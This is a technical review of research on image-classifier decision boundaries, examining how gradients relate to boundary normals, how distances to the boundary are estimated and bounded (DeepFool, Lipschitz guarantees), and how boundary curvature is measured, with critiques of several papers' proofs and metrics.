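Wang and colleagues' Proposition 1 limits how far the gradient at an image can differ from the normal at the nearest boundary point. They take the saliency map g(x) to be the gradient of the network's output and assume that it changes slowly around the image:

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ λ ‖x′ − x‖ for every x′ within a distance δ of x

If the nearest boundary point x′ is within this distance and n is the normal there, they conclude that ‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ ‖x′ − x‖. To prove this, they set n equal to g(x′) and apply the assumption. The result therefore depends on λ being small, but in a ReLU network λ can be very large for an image close to a surface where the gradient jumps.

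The step n = g(x′) is valid for a two-class network with a single score that is zero on the boundary. For networks with many classes, Wang and colleagues use the gradient of one class's logit, which is generally not the boundary normal. In the three-class example, the logits are linear, so each logit gradient is the same everywhere and λ is zero. Proposition 1 would then imply that the gradient of class 1's logit equals the normal of the boundary with class 2, but the two are 45 degrees apart. The modified VGG19 network that Lerma and Lucas built has the same problem at every boundary point, because the function they added to all the logits changed the logit gradients but not the normals.

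Replacing the logit with the margin function for the two classes that meet at x′ repairs the argument. Call this function F, and suppose its gradient satisfies the same assumption. Dividing by the length of the gradient at the boundary then gives a limit on the angle θ between the two gradients:

sin θ ≤ λd / ‖∇F(x′)‖

where d is the boundary distance. This version holds with any number of classes, and it does not change if one multiplies all the logits by a constant, because λ and the gradient's length change by the same factor. It covers the margin gradient only. The loss gradient needs the further condition that one rival dominates its weighted sum.

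### Smoothing with noise

Wang and colleagues argue that adding noise should bring the gradient closer to the boundary normal. Their Theorem 1 concerns randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. The theorem assumes a single-unit network, m(x) = ReLU(w · x), smoothed with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. It also assumes that the smoothed gradient has length at least c between the image and the nearest adversarial example. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradients at these two points differ by at most an amount proportional to 1/σ.

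The theorem supports much less than it appears to. The gradient of a single ReLU unit is either w or zero, so averaging it over noise gives a multiple of w whatever the value of σ. The direction is therefore fixed, and only the length is left to bound. One step of the proof is also invalid. Wang and colleagues first show that the difference between the gradients is at most a constant times the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They then replace this distance with the radius within which randomised smoothing guarantees the label. That radius is a lower bound on the distance, so it can't replace the distance in an upper bound.

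The underlying idea can still be put on a sound footing. Suppose the margin gradient of some network never exceeds a length K, and let F_σ be the average of its margin function over normally distributed noise. Differentiating this average gives

‖∇F_σ(x) − ∇F_σ(x′)‖ ≤ √(2/π) K ‖x − x′‖ / σ

for any two points x and x′. More noise therefore puts a tighter limit on how fast the gradient can change. The result concerns the boundary of the smoothed margin function, however, which may lie some way from that of the original network.

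Wang and colleagues also tested smoothing on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. For 500 images, with 50 noisy copies of each, they compared the averaged gradients at the image and at an adversarial example, and they report that the trend with growing noise agreed with the theorem. But their search for the adversarial example stopped only when fewer than 10% of the noisy copies kept the original label, which is well past a tie. They also plotted the length of the difference between the two gradients, not the angle, and that length can shrink because averaging over noise shortens the gradients, even if it doesn't align them.

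### The measured gap

Their main experiment compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find. They used ResNet-50 networks and correctly labelled images, 1,500 from ImageNet and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. To find boundary points, they ran three attacks and kept the closest adversarial example. The attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps while staying within a size limit; AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size; and an attack by Carlini and Wagner.

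| Dataset and training | Average l2 gap between gradients | Average distance to point found | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 8.48 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet, robust (l2 limit 3.0) | 0.41 | 2.617 | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, robust (max-norm limit 4/255) | 2.25 | 2.058 | 98.9% |
| ImageNet, robust (max-norm limit 8/255) | 1.61 | 1.949 | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 59.9 | 0.120 | 98.7% |
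| CIFAR-10, robust (l2 limit 0.5) | 1.23 | 1.096 | 99.9% |

The gap is much smaller for the robust models, although their boundary points are farther away and the gradient has more room to turn. Wang and colleagues conclude that gradients in robust models align better with boundary normals. That may be true, but the gap is a poor measure of alignment. They do not mention dividing the gradients by their lengths, and for two gradients of lengths a and b at an angle θ,

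gap² = (a − b)² + 4ab sin²(θ/2)

Shorter gradients therefore give a smaller gap even if the angle stays the same. Dividing all the logits of the standard ImageNet model by 21 would reduce its gap from 8.48 to about 0.40, slightly below that of the best robust model, without changing any label, boundary or angle. Dividing by 49 would have the same effect for the standard CIFAR-10 model. A difference in gradient length is a realistic explanation for the robust models' smaller gaps, since Srinivas and Fleuret note that adversarial training is often linked to penalties on gradient length.

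If no attack succeeded, the search returned the last point that PGD had reached, which still had the original label. This happened for 28% of the images with the standard ImageNet model and 26% with the l2-trained one, so some of the gradients counted as boundary gradients may come from points that are not near a boundary. Almost every search on CIFAR-10 succeeded, so failed searches cannot explain the large gap there. The comparison on both datasets also uses gradients of a single logit, which need not be perpendicular to the boundary even at a point exactly on it.

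### Evidence about direction

Measurements that do not depend on gradient length give some support to the idea that gradients change direction less in robust models. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) compares adversarial changes to an image with the direction in which a slight change alters the logits most. The two directions agreed less as the adversarial changes grew, as expected if the gradients were changing direction, and agreed more closely in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. However, the comparison direction depends on all the logits at once and is not a boundary normal.

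*Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (2021) uses DeepFool, an attack that moves to where the boundary would be if the logits were linear, then repeats from there. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, DeepFool needed three rounds for a robust ResNet-50 and five for a standard one, even though the robust model's boundary was farther away. Multiplying all the logits by a constant would not change DeepFool's steps, so a difference in overall gradient length between the models cannot explain the result. But DeepFool may also need extra rounds when the gradient changes only in length along the way, not in direction, as inside the sphere.

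Another common measure compares the change made by a one-step attack with the change made by PGD. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses the cosine of the angle between them to detect networks whose gradients mislead attackers. A small value means that the gradient at the image poorly predicts where the loss is high. But PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed limit, and that point may lie well beyond the nearest boundary and in another direction.

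In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a 12-layer network with smooth activation functions to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10. For each image, they searched for the closest point where the two classes tie and measured the angle between the direction to that point and the direction given by the gradient. The angles were far from zero and tended to be larger for images farther from the boundary. Even the smallest angles at a given distance grew roughly in proportion to that distance. A gradient that turns steadily on the way to the boundary would produce this pattern.

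A straight line in the gradient's direction reached the boundary at only 1.06 times the shortest distance on average, though for 7% of the images the line left the set of valid images first. If the boundary were flat, a path of that length would be about 19 degrees off the normal. In a separate example, minimising the loss for the wrong label within an l2 distance of 0.5 produced a change that pointed only 12.7 degrees away from the closest point where the labels tied, but the change was 0.494 long and that point was 0.178 away.

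Yousefzadeh and O'Leary could not guarantee that they had found the closest points on the decision boundary, but several optimisation methods almost always gave the same results. Their network was much simpler than current image classifiers. It had an accuracy of 84% and took as input 200 wavelet coefficients, a compressed description of each image, instead of pixels. It also had only two classes, so no third class could affect the direction of the loss gradient. They expected the same behaviour in networks trained on pixels but did not report angles for any such network.

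## How well does the gradient predict the distance to the boundary?

Dividing the value of a margin function by the length of its gradient gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary. The estimate is exact when the logits are linear in the pixels, but otherwise it can be too large or too small. An attack that crosses the boundary gives an upper bound on the true distance, and an upper bound on the gradient's length throughout a neighbourhood of the image gives a lower bound on the distance.

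### The first-order estimate

Suppose a classifier labels image x as class y, and k is a rival class. For a small change δ,

F_yk(x + δ) ≈ F_yk(x) + ∇F_yk(x) · δ

The right-hand side is zero, which means a tie, when ∇F_yk(x) · δ = −F_yk(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can achieve:

|∇F_yk · δ| ≤ ‖∇F_yk‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the max norm is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Some change always achieves equality, so the estimated distance to the tie is |F_yk| / ‖∇F_yk‖_q:

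| Norm | Estimated distance to the tie | Step |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | F / ‖∇F‖₂ | −F ∇F / ‖∇F‖₂² |
| max norm | F / ‖∇F‖₁ | −F sign(∇F) / ‖∇F‖₁ |

The estimated distance to the boundary is the smallest of these values over all rivals. In the three-class example, class 2 is also nearer than class 3 in the max norm, at 0.5 against 0.667, but the order can differ between norms. A gradient spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an l1 norm about 55 times its l2 norm, while a gradient with only one nonzero value has equal l1 and l2 norms. A rival with an evenly spread gradient may therefore be the nearest in the max norm but not in l2.

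The formula ignores the limits on pixel values. For example, in the two-pixel linear model with w = (3, 4) and b = −2, the unrestricted step from an image with values 0.2 and 0.9 is (−0.264, −0.352), which would make the first pixel negative. The shortest valid step to the boundary sets that pixel to zero and changes the second by −0.4. Its length is 0.447, compared with 0.440 for the unrestricted step. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives a fast way to solve the same linear problem within the pixel limits.

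A larger logit margin need not mean a larger distance, because the estimated distance is the margin divided by the gradient's length. An image with a margin of 6 and a gradient of length 12 is an estimated 0.5 from the boundary, while one with a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 1 is an estimated 2 away. Xu and colleagues object on these grounds to training methods that use the logit margin to find the images nearest the boundary. They also consider the first-order estimate inaccurate.

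The estimate can be wrong even when the gradient lies along the shortest path to the boundary. Let F(x) = 1 − ‖x‖², whose boundary is a circle of radius 1, and take an image 0.5 from the centre. The margin is 0.75 and the gradient has length 1, so the estimate is 0.75, but the boundary is only 0.5 away. The estimate is too large because the gradient doubles in length between the image and the boundary. The estimate can also be too small. For F = x1 exp(x2), it is 0.707 at (1, 0), but the true distance is 1.

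### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned the estimate into an attack by repeating it. In each round, the attack estimates the distance from the current point to a tie with each rival class and takes the estimated step to the nearest tie. It stops once the label changes, then enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary. With two classes, this amounts to Newton's method for finding where a function is zero.

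Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that DeepFool may not find the smallest change, because each round takes the best step from the current point rather than from the original image. For F = x1 exp(x2), DeepFool approaches a boundary point at a distance of 1.23 from the starting point. In the circle example, its first step of 0.75 crosses the boundary, and it stops on the other side.

Later search methods are designed to reduce these errors. Hein and Andriushchenko use a binary search to land on the boundary instead of beyond it. Xu and colleagues use the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which also steps repeatedly to the linearised boundary but pulls each new point towards the original image. Given enough rounds, the attack reliably found boundary points that were closer to the original than any others nearby, though a closer one might exist elsewhere. Xu and colleagues found it too slow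 to run throughout training.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published some of the first distance measurements for large image networks. Their figures are the average l2 length of the change divided by the l2 length of the image:

| Network and images | DeepFool | Search by Szegedy and colleagues | Fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
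| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | not reported | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | not reported | 0.047 |

These networks are now of historical interest. For GoogLeNet, a change with about one five-hundredth the norm of the image was enough, on average, to change the predicted class. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations, which suggests the linear approximation was fairly good over these short distances. On LeNet, it took 110 milliseconds per digit, compared with more than four seconds for the older search.

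The comparison exaggerates the weakness of the fast gradient sign method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single step size for all images, large enough to change 90% of the labels, so it moved many images farther than necessary. They also measured the steps in l2, although the method suits the max norm. On the first four networks, its changes were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's in the max norm, compared with 3.5 to 5 times in l2.

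### A guaranteed lower bound

The first-order estimate uses the gradient at one point and offers no protection against what happens farther away. Hein and Andriushchenko replaced that gradient with the largest one anywhere within a distance R of the image. Their proof starts from an exact formula for the margin after a change:

F_yk(x + δ) = F_yk(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇F_yk(x + tδ) · δ dt

The label can change only if the integral cancels the margin. By Hölder's inequality, the integral is no larger than ‖δ‖_p times the largest dual norm of the gradient along the way. Every change smaller than the following value therefore keeps the label:

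α = min{ R, min_k F_yk(x) / M_k }, where M_k is the largest ‖∇F_yk(u)‖_q with ‖u − x‖_p ≤ R

M_k is a local Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the margin changes within the ball of radius R. The guarantee cannot exceed R, because M_k does not limit the gradient outside the ball. A larger ball raises this cap but may contain steeper gradients, so one chooses the R that gives the largest α.

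In the circle example, the largest gradient within distance R of the image has length 1 + 2R, and the best choice of R guarantees that the boundary is at least 0.41 away. The true distance is 0.5, and the first-order estimate is 0.75. The guarantee cannot exceed the first-order estimate, because the largest gradient within R is at least as large as the gradient at the image. The two are equal for a linear classifier without limits on pixel values.

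Hein and Andriushchenko assumed smooth logits, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives the same ratio of margin to local Lipschitz constant for any Lipschitz continuous classifier, including ReLU networks. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, presents a simpler version with one Lipschitz constant K for the whole logit vector. In l2, no margin can then change by more than √2 K times the size of the change to the image, so the guaranteed distance is the smallest margin divided by √2 K. This is cruder than treating each margin separately, and adding the same function to every logit can make K arbitrarily large without changing any M_k.

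M_k is hard to compute. Sampling gradients in the ball cannot give a guarantee, because the steepest point may lie between the samples. Hein and Andriushchenko derived computable upper limits on M_k for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, and for networks with one hidden layer. They note that the same technique works for deeper networks in principle, but the computation grows rapidly because it must treat almost every path through the network separately.

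A Lipschitz constant for the entire image space takes much less computation than a local one, since one can calculate it once from the weights. Hein and Andriushchenko compared both kinds on networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 with various methods of regularisation. The local constants gave guarantees about 1.4 to 8 times as large as the global ones did. They argue that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions and change sharply between them. Its global constant would depend only on the sharp transitions, even for an image far from them.

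### A bound along one direction

*Neural Expansion* (2026) keeps the gradient at the original image and subtracts an allowance for the error of the linear approximation. It considers the distance one can travel from x in a direction d before the label changes. Let m be the smallest margin over all rivals, J the table of all the logits' gradients at x, and e an upper limit on the approximation error, summed over the logits. Then

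distance along d ≥ (m − e) / ‖Jd‖₁

The vector Jd lists how fast each logit changes along d. The bound is large in directions that barely affect the logits, but it can be far below the true distance to the boundary because it includes changes in every logit, even irrelevant ones. In the three-class example, where e is zero, the bound is exact for the shortest step towards class 2. Along the shortest step towards class 3, it is 0.37, but the label does not change until 0.89.

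The limit e must hold all the way to the boundary, whose distance is unknown beforehand. If we can establish e only up to some distance, the guarantee stops there too, just as the previous bound is capped at R. A less linear network needs a larger e, and once e reaches m, the bound gives no information. *Neural Expansion* also derives a bound for all directions at once. This bound requires e to hold in every direction and divides by the network's greatest sensitivity.

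*Neural Expansion* supports the linear approximation with measurements on a small network for handwritten digits. The measurements give the distance one can move before the cosine similarity between the actual and predicted activations in the last hidden layer falls below 0.95. After training, this distance was about three times as long in the least sensitive directions as in the most sensitive. The approximation therefore broke down soonest in the directions that matter most to an attacker. In related measurements, 80% to 95% of the loss gradient often lay in the five most sensitive directions. The cosine is also a weak test of the error e, since two vectors can point the same way but differ greatly in length.

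### Misleading gradients in robustness tests

A gradient at the original image can give the wrong distance for several reasons. The gradient may turn or change length before the boundary, as in the examples above. A class that looks distant may also turn out to be nearer. Suppose a network has the margins

F_12 = 1 − x1 and F_13 = 3 − 5 ReLU(x1 − 0.2)

At x1 = 0, the second margin has a gradient of zero, so the estimated distance to class 3 is infinite, and the estimated boundary distance is 1. But the ReLU unit switches on at x1 = 0.2, and class 3 ties with class 1 at x1 = 0.8.

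Softmax saturation causes a different problem by making the loss gradient tiny without changing the margin gradient. Consider a linear two-class model whose margin gradient has length 1, and an image at distance 5 from the boundary. The margin formula gives exactly 5. Extrapolating the loss linearly to log 2, its value at the boundary, gives about 103, because the loss gradient at the image has length only 0.0067.

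An attack that uses only the signs of the loss gradient can still work when the gradient's values are small, but not when they are zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1 once the margin in a two-class network exceeds about 17. Parts of the loss gradient then become zero, and the rest may become too small to represent as the margin grows. An attack that follows this gradient can stay at its starting point, so no label changes and the network looks robust. Multiplying the logits by a large constant can be enough to produce this result. Some early defences appeared to succeed partly because their gradients vanished, and attacks that worked directly on the logits could still defeat them.

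Robustness tests often use losses based on the margin because these do not saturate. Testers also combine several attacks, starting points and step sizes, and some add attacks that need no gradients. The smallest perturbation they find that changes the predicted class is the best available upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If all the attacks fail within a given distance, the boundary may still be closer than that.

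Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that measuring robustness with a single weak attack can be misleading. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on images made with the fast gradient sign method and tracked its robustness using this method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method overestimated the benefit of the training. DeepFool also detected a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data, which the fast gradient sign method missed. On some datasets, the fast gradient sign method could not change every label even with very large steps.

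### Is a classifier most sensitive at its boundary?

*Dynamics to decision* proves that a network's sensitivity does not always peak near its decision boundaries, so a gradient's length does not reliably indicate how close the boundary is. Several studies have nonetheless found that networks respond most strongly to small changes near their boundaries.

Its main results assume that the images of each class form a round, normally distributed cloud, that the clouds have the same spread σ and that the classes are equally common. They also assume that the network can represent the best possible solution and that training finds it, as if there were unlimited data. With two classes, the best boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres of the clouds, μ₀ and μ₁. Let r be the signed distance from this surface. The logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities is

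log(p₁ / p₀) = αr, where α = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ / σ²

The squared terms in the two normal distributions cancel, which leaves a linear function. Optimal cross-entropy training gives a logit equal to this function, so the logit's gradient has length α everywhere. The first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, αr/α, is therefore exact at any distance.

Training the logit with squared error and targets of −1 and 1 gives the same boundary but a different logit, tanh(αr/2), whose gradient is longest at the boundary and shrinks on either side. The first-order estimate of the distance becomes sinh(αr)/α, which is always too large away from the boundary. With α = 1, the estimate for an image 3 away from the boundary is about 10. A peak in sensitivity at the boundary makes the estimate worse because the gradient at the image is shorter than the gradients nearer the boundary.

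This error complicates one of the paper's experiments, which took a small network that separated two interleaved crescents of points and fine-tuned it to concentrate the sensitivity of its last hidden layer near the boundary. The median first-order estimate of the distance was 2.18 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.95 after the same amount of ordinary training, and accuracy was almost identical. *Dynamics to decision* describes this as improved robustness. But the fine-tuning penalised changes to the original logits to keep the boundary in place, and it made the logit's gradient shrink faster away from the boundary. Much of the increase may therefore come from error in the estimate rather than a larger distance.

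With more than two classes, even the sensitivity of the probabilities may not peak at the boundary. *Dynamics to decision* considers three classes whose centres form an equilateral triangle, and a boundary point where the two leading classes each have probability a. If a is between about 0.379 and 0.5, sensitivity falls as one moves away from the boundary at a right angle. If a is between 1/3 and about 0.379, which happens near the point where all three classes meet, sensitivity rises instead. In both cases, the most sensitive direction is perpendicular to the boundary. A small network trained on 21,000 points from three classes arranged this way showed both patterns.

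The paper's counterexample for hidden layers, which does not require normally distributed classes, has two hidden units, tanh(x1) and tanh(2(x1 − 1)). The logit equals the first unit, so the boundary is at x1 = 0. The logit's gradient is largest there, with length 1, and falls to 0.42 at x1 = 1. Over the same distance, the sensitivity of the hidden layer as a whole rises from 1.01 to 2.04 because the second unit responds strongly near x1 = 1. The second unit has no effect on the label.

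These results do not predict constant sensitivity in an actual image classifier, because natural images do not form round clusters and real training does not reach the theoretical optimum. But they do show that a peak in sensitivity is not enough on its own to locate a decision boundary.

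## What shape do measured decision boundaries have near images?

Decision boundaries usually lie close to natural images in many directions, and are almost flat along most directions and strongly curved along a few. Researchers measure this by starting from chosen images and locating points on the boundary one at a time.

### Finding points on the boundary

The simplest way to locate a decision boundary is bisection. One takes two images that the classifier labels differently, classifies the image halfway between them, and keeps a half of the line whose ends still have different labels. Twenty repetitions locate a crossing to within a millionth of the starting distance. The result applies only to that line, and the boundary may be much closer in another direction.

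Finding the nearest point requires a search over directions. Paiton and colleagues look for the change δ that minimises

1 / L(x + δ) + c‖δ‖

The first term falls as the loss rises, and the second favours short changes. The change must also alter the label and keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. A binary search sets the weight c.

They then repeat the search, requiring each new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. This procedure is greedy, meaning it fixes each direction before looking for the next. The length of the first change is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and a better search could find closer points along the later directions too.

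Many attacks clip pixel values that leave the valid range. Clipping some pixels but not others changes a vector's direction, so perpendicular directions may not stay perpendicular. Paiton and colleagues checked two earlier methods, one by Florian Tramèr and others (2017) and one by Warren He and others (2018), on 100 handwritten digits. After clipping, no two of the supposedly perpendicular directions were exactly perpendicular. Conclusions about the number of separate adversarial directions around an image are therefore doubtful if they rest on such directions.

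### Distances in many directions

Paiton and colleagues ran their search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, which all the networks under study labelled correctly. They found 50 perpendicular directions for every image. They used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and compared a standard and a robust version of each. Adversarial training for the robust versions used perturbations of size 0.5. The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks after changes of various l2 sizes along the first and tenth directions:

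| l2 size | Standard, first direction | Robust, first direction | Standard, tenth direction | Robust, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% | 83.82% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% | 10.48% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% | 0% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.33% | 0% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.72% | 0% | 17.26% |

Each figure is the network's ordinary test accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that kept their label after a change of size 0.25 along the nearest direction found. The standard network's 1.91% therefore means that 2 images kept their label, and the robust network's 79.93% means that 88 did. A change of this size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about one brightness level out of 255.

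Along the tenth direction, 89 images still crossed the standard network's boundary within 0.25. For the robust network, the distance to the boundary rose more sharply over the first few directions. A change of size 0.5 altered 28 labels along the first direction, 7 along the second and 4 along the tenth. Paiton and colleagues report that people begin to notice the changes at about the twentieth direction for the robust network and only beyond the fiftieth for the standard one.

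A single flat boundary would behave differently. If the first direction ran exactly along its normal, every direction at right angles would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. If the search missed the normal, later directions could reach the boundary, but their lengths ℓ_i would have to satisfy

Σ_i d² / ℓ_i² ≤ 1

where d is the true boundary distance. Ten perpendicular directions that each reach a flat boundary at 0.25 therefore require d to be 0.08 or less. Yet the search found a crossing within 0.1 for only 46 of the 100 images. Either it missed closer points for many of the others, or the boundary bends or consists of several pieces.

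If the boundaries with the nine rival classes were flat, an exact search could find at most nine perpendicular directions, so 50 directions suggest that the boundaries bend somewhat. For example, if the boundary is a sphere enclosing the image, with a radius 2.5 times the shortest distance from the image to the boundary, a step at right angles to the shortest one reaches the boundary at only twice that distance.

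Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within the space spanned by the first m directions and located the boundary along each by binary search. The average distance rose smoothly with m, but less than proportionally. This is weaker evidence of a nearby boundary than the results for the perpendicular directions, because the typical distance to a flat boundary in a random direction also grows only as the square root of m. They also counted only crossings within the valid pixel range, which excluded up to 60% of the directions for the standard network and 40% for the robust one. Crossings outside the range tend to be farther away, so the averages probably underestimate the distance to the boundary.

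The decision boundary was about equally far from images in the two standard architectures, but it was farther away in the robust WideResNet than in the robust ResNet-50. For over 95% of handwritten digits, the search found fewer than 30 perpendicular directions, probably because most pixels are already close to pure black or white and can change in only one direction. Results for the digit networks differed less between five training runs than between images, so Paiton and colleagues used only one training run for each CIFAR-10 network.

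The searches also recorded which rival class lay across each boundary. Adversarial training made the mix of nearby rivals more even for eight of the ten original classes with ResNet-50 (all but birds and ships) and for six with WideResNet.

### Computing curvature

Let z be a point on the boundary between y and k, H the Hessian of F_yk at z, and v a direction along the boundary. The curvature in that direction is

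κ(v) = −vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F_yk(z)‖)

The minus sign makes the curvature positive where the boundary wraps around the image and negative where the boundary bulges towards the image. If the curvature is positive at the boundary point nearest to the image, the radius of curvature there can't be smaller than the distance to the image, because other points on the boundary would then be closer.

To treat all directions together, one restricts H to the directions along the boundary. With the unit normal n = ∇F_yk / ‖∇F_yk‖, the matrix P = I − nnᵀ removes the part of any vector that lies along the normal. The eigenvalues of

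S = −PHP / ‖∇F_yk(z)‖

for directions along the boundary are the principal curvatures, and the corresponding eigenvectors are the principal directions. A CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 principal curvatures at each boundary point. Their average is the mean curvature.

Without this restriction, the Hessian can suggest curvature where the boundary is flat. For example, F = x1 exp(x2) has a flat boundary, but its full Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues of 1 and −1. The restricted Hessian correctly gives a curvature of zero. Multiplying all the logits by any smooth positive function of the image does not change the curvature computed this way, so it is a property of the boundary itself.

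In a ReLU network, the formula gives zero on every flat piece of the boundary and is undefined at the ridges, so Paiton and colleagues used ELU units. An ELU returns x for positive inputs and exp(x) − 1 for negative ones, so its slope changes continuously. Replacing ReLUs with ELUs had little effect on accuracy, with or without attacks.

The alternative is to keep the ReLU network and compare its gradients at two points a small distance h apart:

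Hv ≈ (∇F(z + hv) − ∇F(z)) / h

This method treats a series of small ridges as a smooth bend, so the result depends on h. If h is too small, both points usually lie in the same activation region, and the estimate is zero. Jetley, Lord and Torr used this method in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) and say that the studies they built on did too.

### A few strongly curved directions

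Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two older networks, LeNet and Network in Network. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, and a few were strongly positive or negative. They then collected the most curved directions from 100 training images and tested them near 1,000 unseen images. For LeNet, the boundary was much more curved along these directions than along random ones. The strongest directions looked like small patches of stripes.

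These shared directions also mattered for attacks. Fawzi and colleagues measured how much of various changes to an image lay within the 200 most important directions, out of 3,072 dimensions. A random change had 25% of its length there, as expected from the number of dimensions. DeepFool's changes had 64% with LeNet and 60% with Network in Network, but the difference between two natural images had only about 10%. The networks were therefore most sensitive to patterns that contribute little to the differences between photographs.

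Paiton and colleagues computed curvature for the ResNet-50 networks at 50 images, using ten directions per image. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. The boundary was more strongly curved within the space spanned by the attack directions than within random spaces. A random direction mixes all the principal directions, so its curvature is close to their average, which a few strongly curved directions barely change.

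Adversarial training flattened the boundary near adversarial examples and, to a lesser extent, at crossings between two test images. It affected curvature more than the choice of architecture did. Paiton and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the curvature measurements on WideResNet, but they used only 10 images and eight directions per image because the measurements required so much computation.

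Both studies found that standard networks' boundaries near natural images have negative curvature on average, so they tend to bulge towards the image. Fawzi and colleagues used this to detect adversarial examples. An adversarial example just across the boundary is on the other side of the same surface, so the curvature measured from there has the opposite sign. Using the sign, they correctly identified at least 93% of the natural images and 93% of the adversarial examples for both CIFAR-10 networks, although their table reverses the signs given in the text. On ImageNet, a similar test also recovered the original label of 92% of adversarial examples for GoogLeNet, but only 74% for VGG-19. Detection became less accurate when they enlarged the perturbations.

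However, the detector's success is not strong evidence about the boundary's curvature. To save computation, the detector takes second derivatives at the image instead of at the boundary. Swapping the two labels reverses the sign of every second derivative of the margin function, including those unrelated to the boundary's shape.

Fawzi and colleagues also asked whether each class in CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, forms one region or many separate ones. They looked for paths between images with the same label that stayed inside the class's region, and when a straight line left the region, they moved its midpoint back in. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs of natural images, and for pairs that included an adversarial example or altered noise. The regions were not convex, though, so the boundary can bulge into a class's region without cutting it into pieces. A random mixture of two images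 from a class kept the label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

### Curved directions and class identity

Jetley and colleagues studied how the strongly curved directions affect a network's output. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to that class's boundary, averaged the Hessians of the margin functions at those boundary points, and took the eigenvectors of the average. They then moved images along these eigenvectors and recorded the logits.

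Moving images of many classes far enough along the most positively curved directions made the network assign them to the chosen class. Adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer made the network label it "frog", and subtracting the pattern often had the same effect. The second-order term in the margin is proportional to s², where s is the distance moved, so a positive coefficient favours the class in both directions. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn this symmetry partly because objects can be either lighter or darker than their background. Moving along negatively curved directions took images out of the class, while moving along flat directions had almost no effect on the logits over a wide range.

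In another test, they kept only the images' components along selected directions. Many networks kept most of their accuracy with relatively few strongly curved directions per class, but not with the same number of flat ones. Attacks lay mostly in the same spaces that were useful for classification. Fawzi and colleagues could find little of the difference between natural images in the curved directions, even though the label depends on them, because a small component can decide the label if the network responds to it strongly enough.

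Removing directions to block attacks tends to reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet pictures from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarged them again, which reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. DeepFool perturbations designed for the original network then changed only 41.65% of labels, down from 100%. Making the perturbations ten times as large raised this to 88.30%, although their norm was still only about 1.5% of the image's.

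### Errors in earlier curvature formulas

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier studies calculated boundary curvature incorrectly. They used spheres, whose principal curvatures all equal 1 divided by the radius, to test their own formula against those from a 2016 paper by Ben Poole and others and a 2019 thesis by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, the average error was 0.1 for Poole's formula, about 150 for Moosavi-Dezfooli's and practically zero for Paiton's.

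The error in Poole's formula is much less serious than this suggests. The formula is the restricted Hessian given above, apart from the sign, and Paiton and colleagues' own derivation contains the same expression. In ten dimensions it gives ten eigenvalues, but the boundary has only nine curvatures. The extra eigenvalue corresponds to the normal direction and is always zero. Nine correct values and one false zero give an average error of exactly 0.1, and the same explanation fits all nine spheres in the test. For a CIFAR-10 network, the mistake would add one zero to 3,071 correct curvatures.

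The formula in the thesis has a flaw that also appears in the paper by Fawzi and colleagues. It uses I − ∇F∇Fᵀ without dividing the gradient by its length, so it removes the normal direction only if the gradient has length 1. On a sphere, the curvatures along the boundary are still correct, but the value for the normal direction can be very large. In a network, the normal direction can also mix with the other directions.

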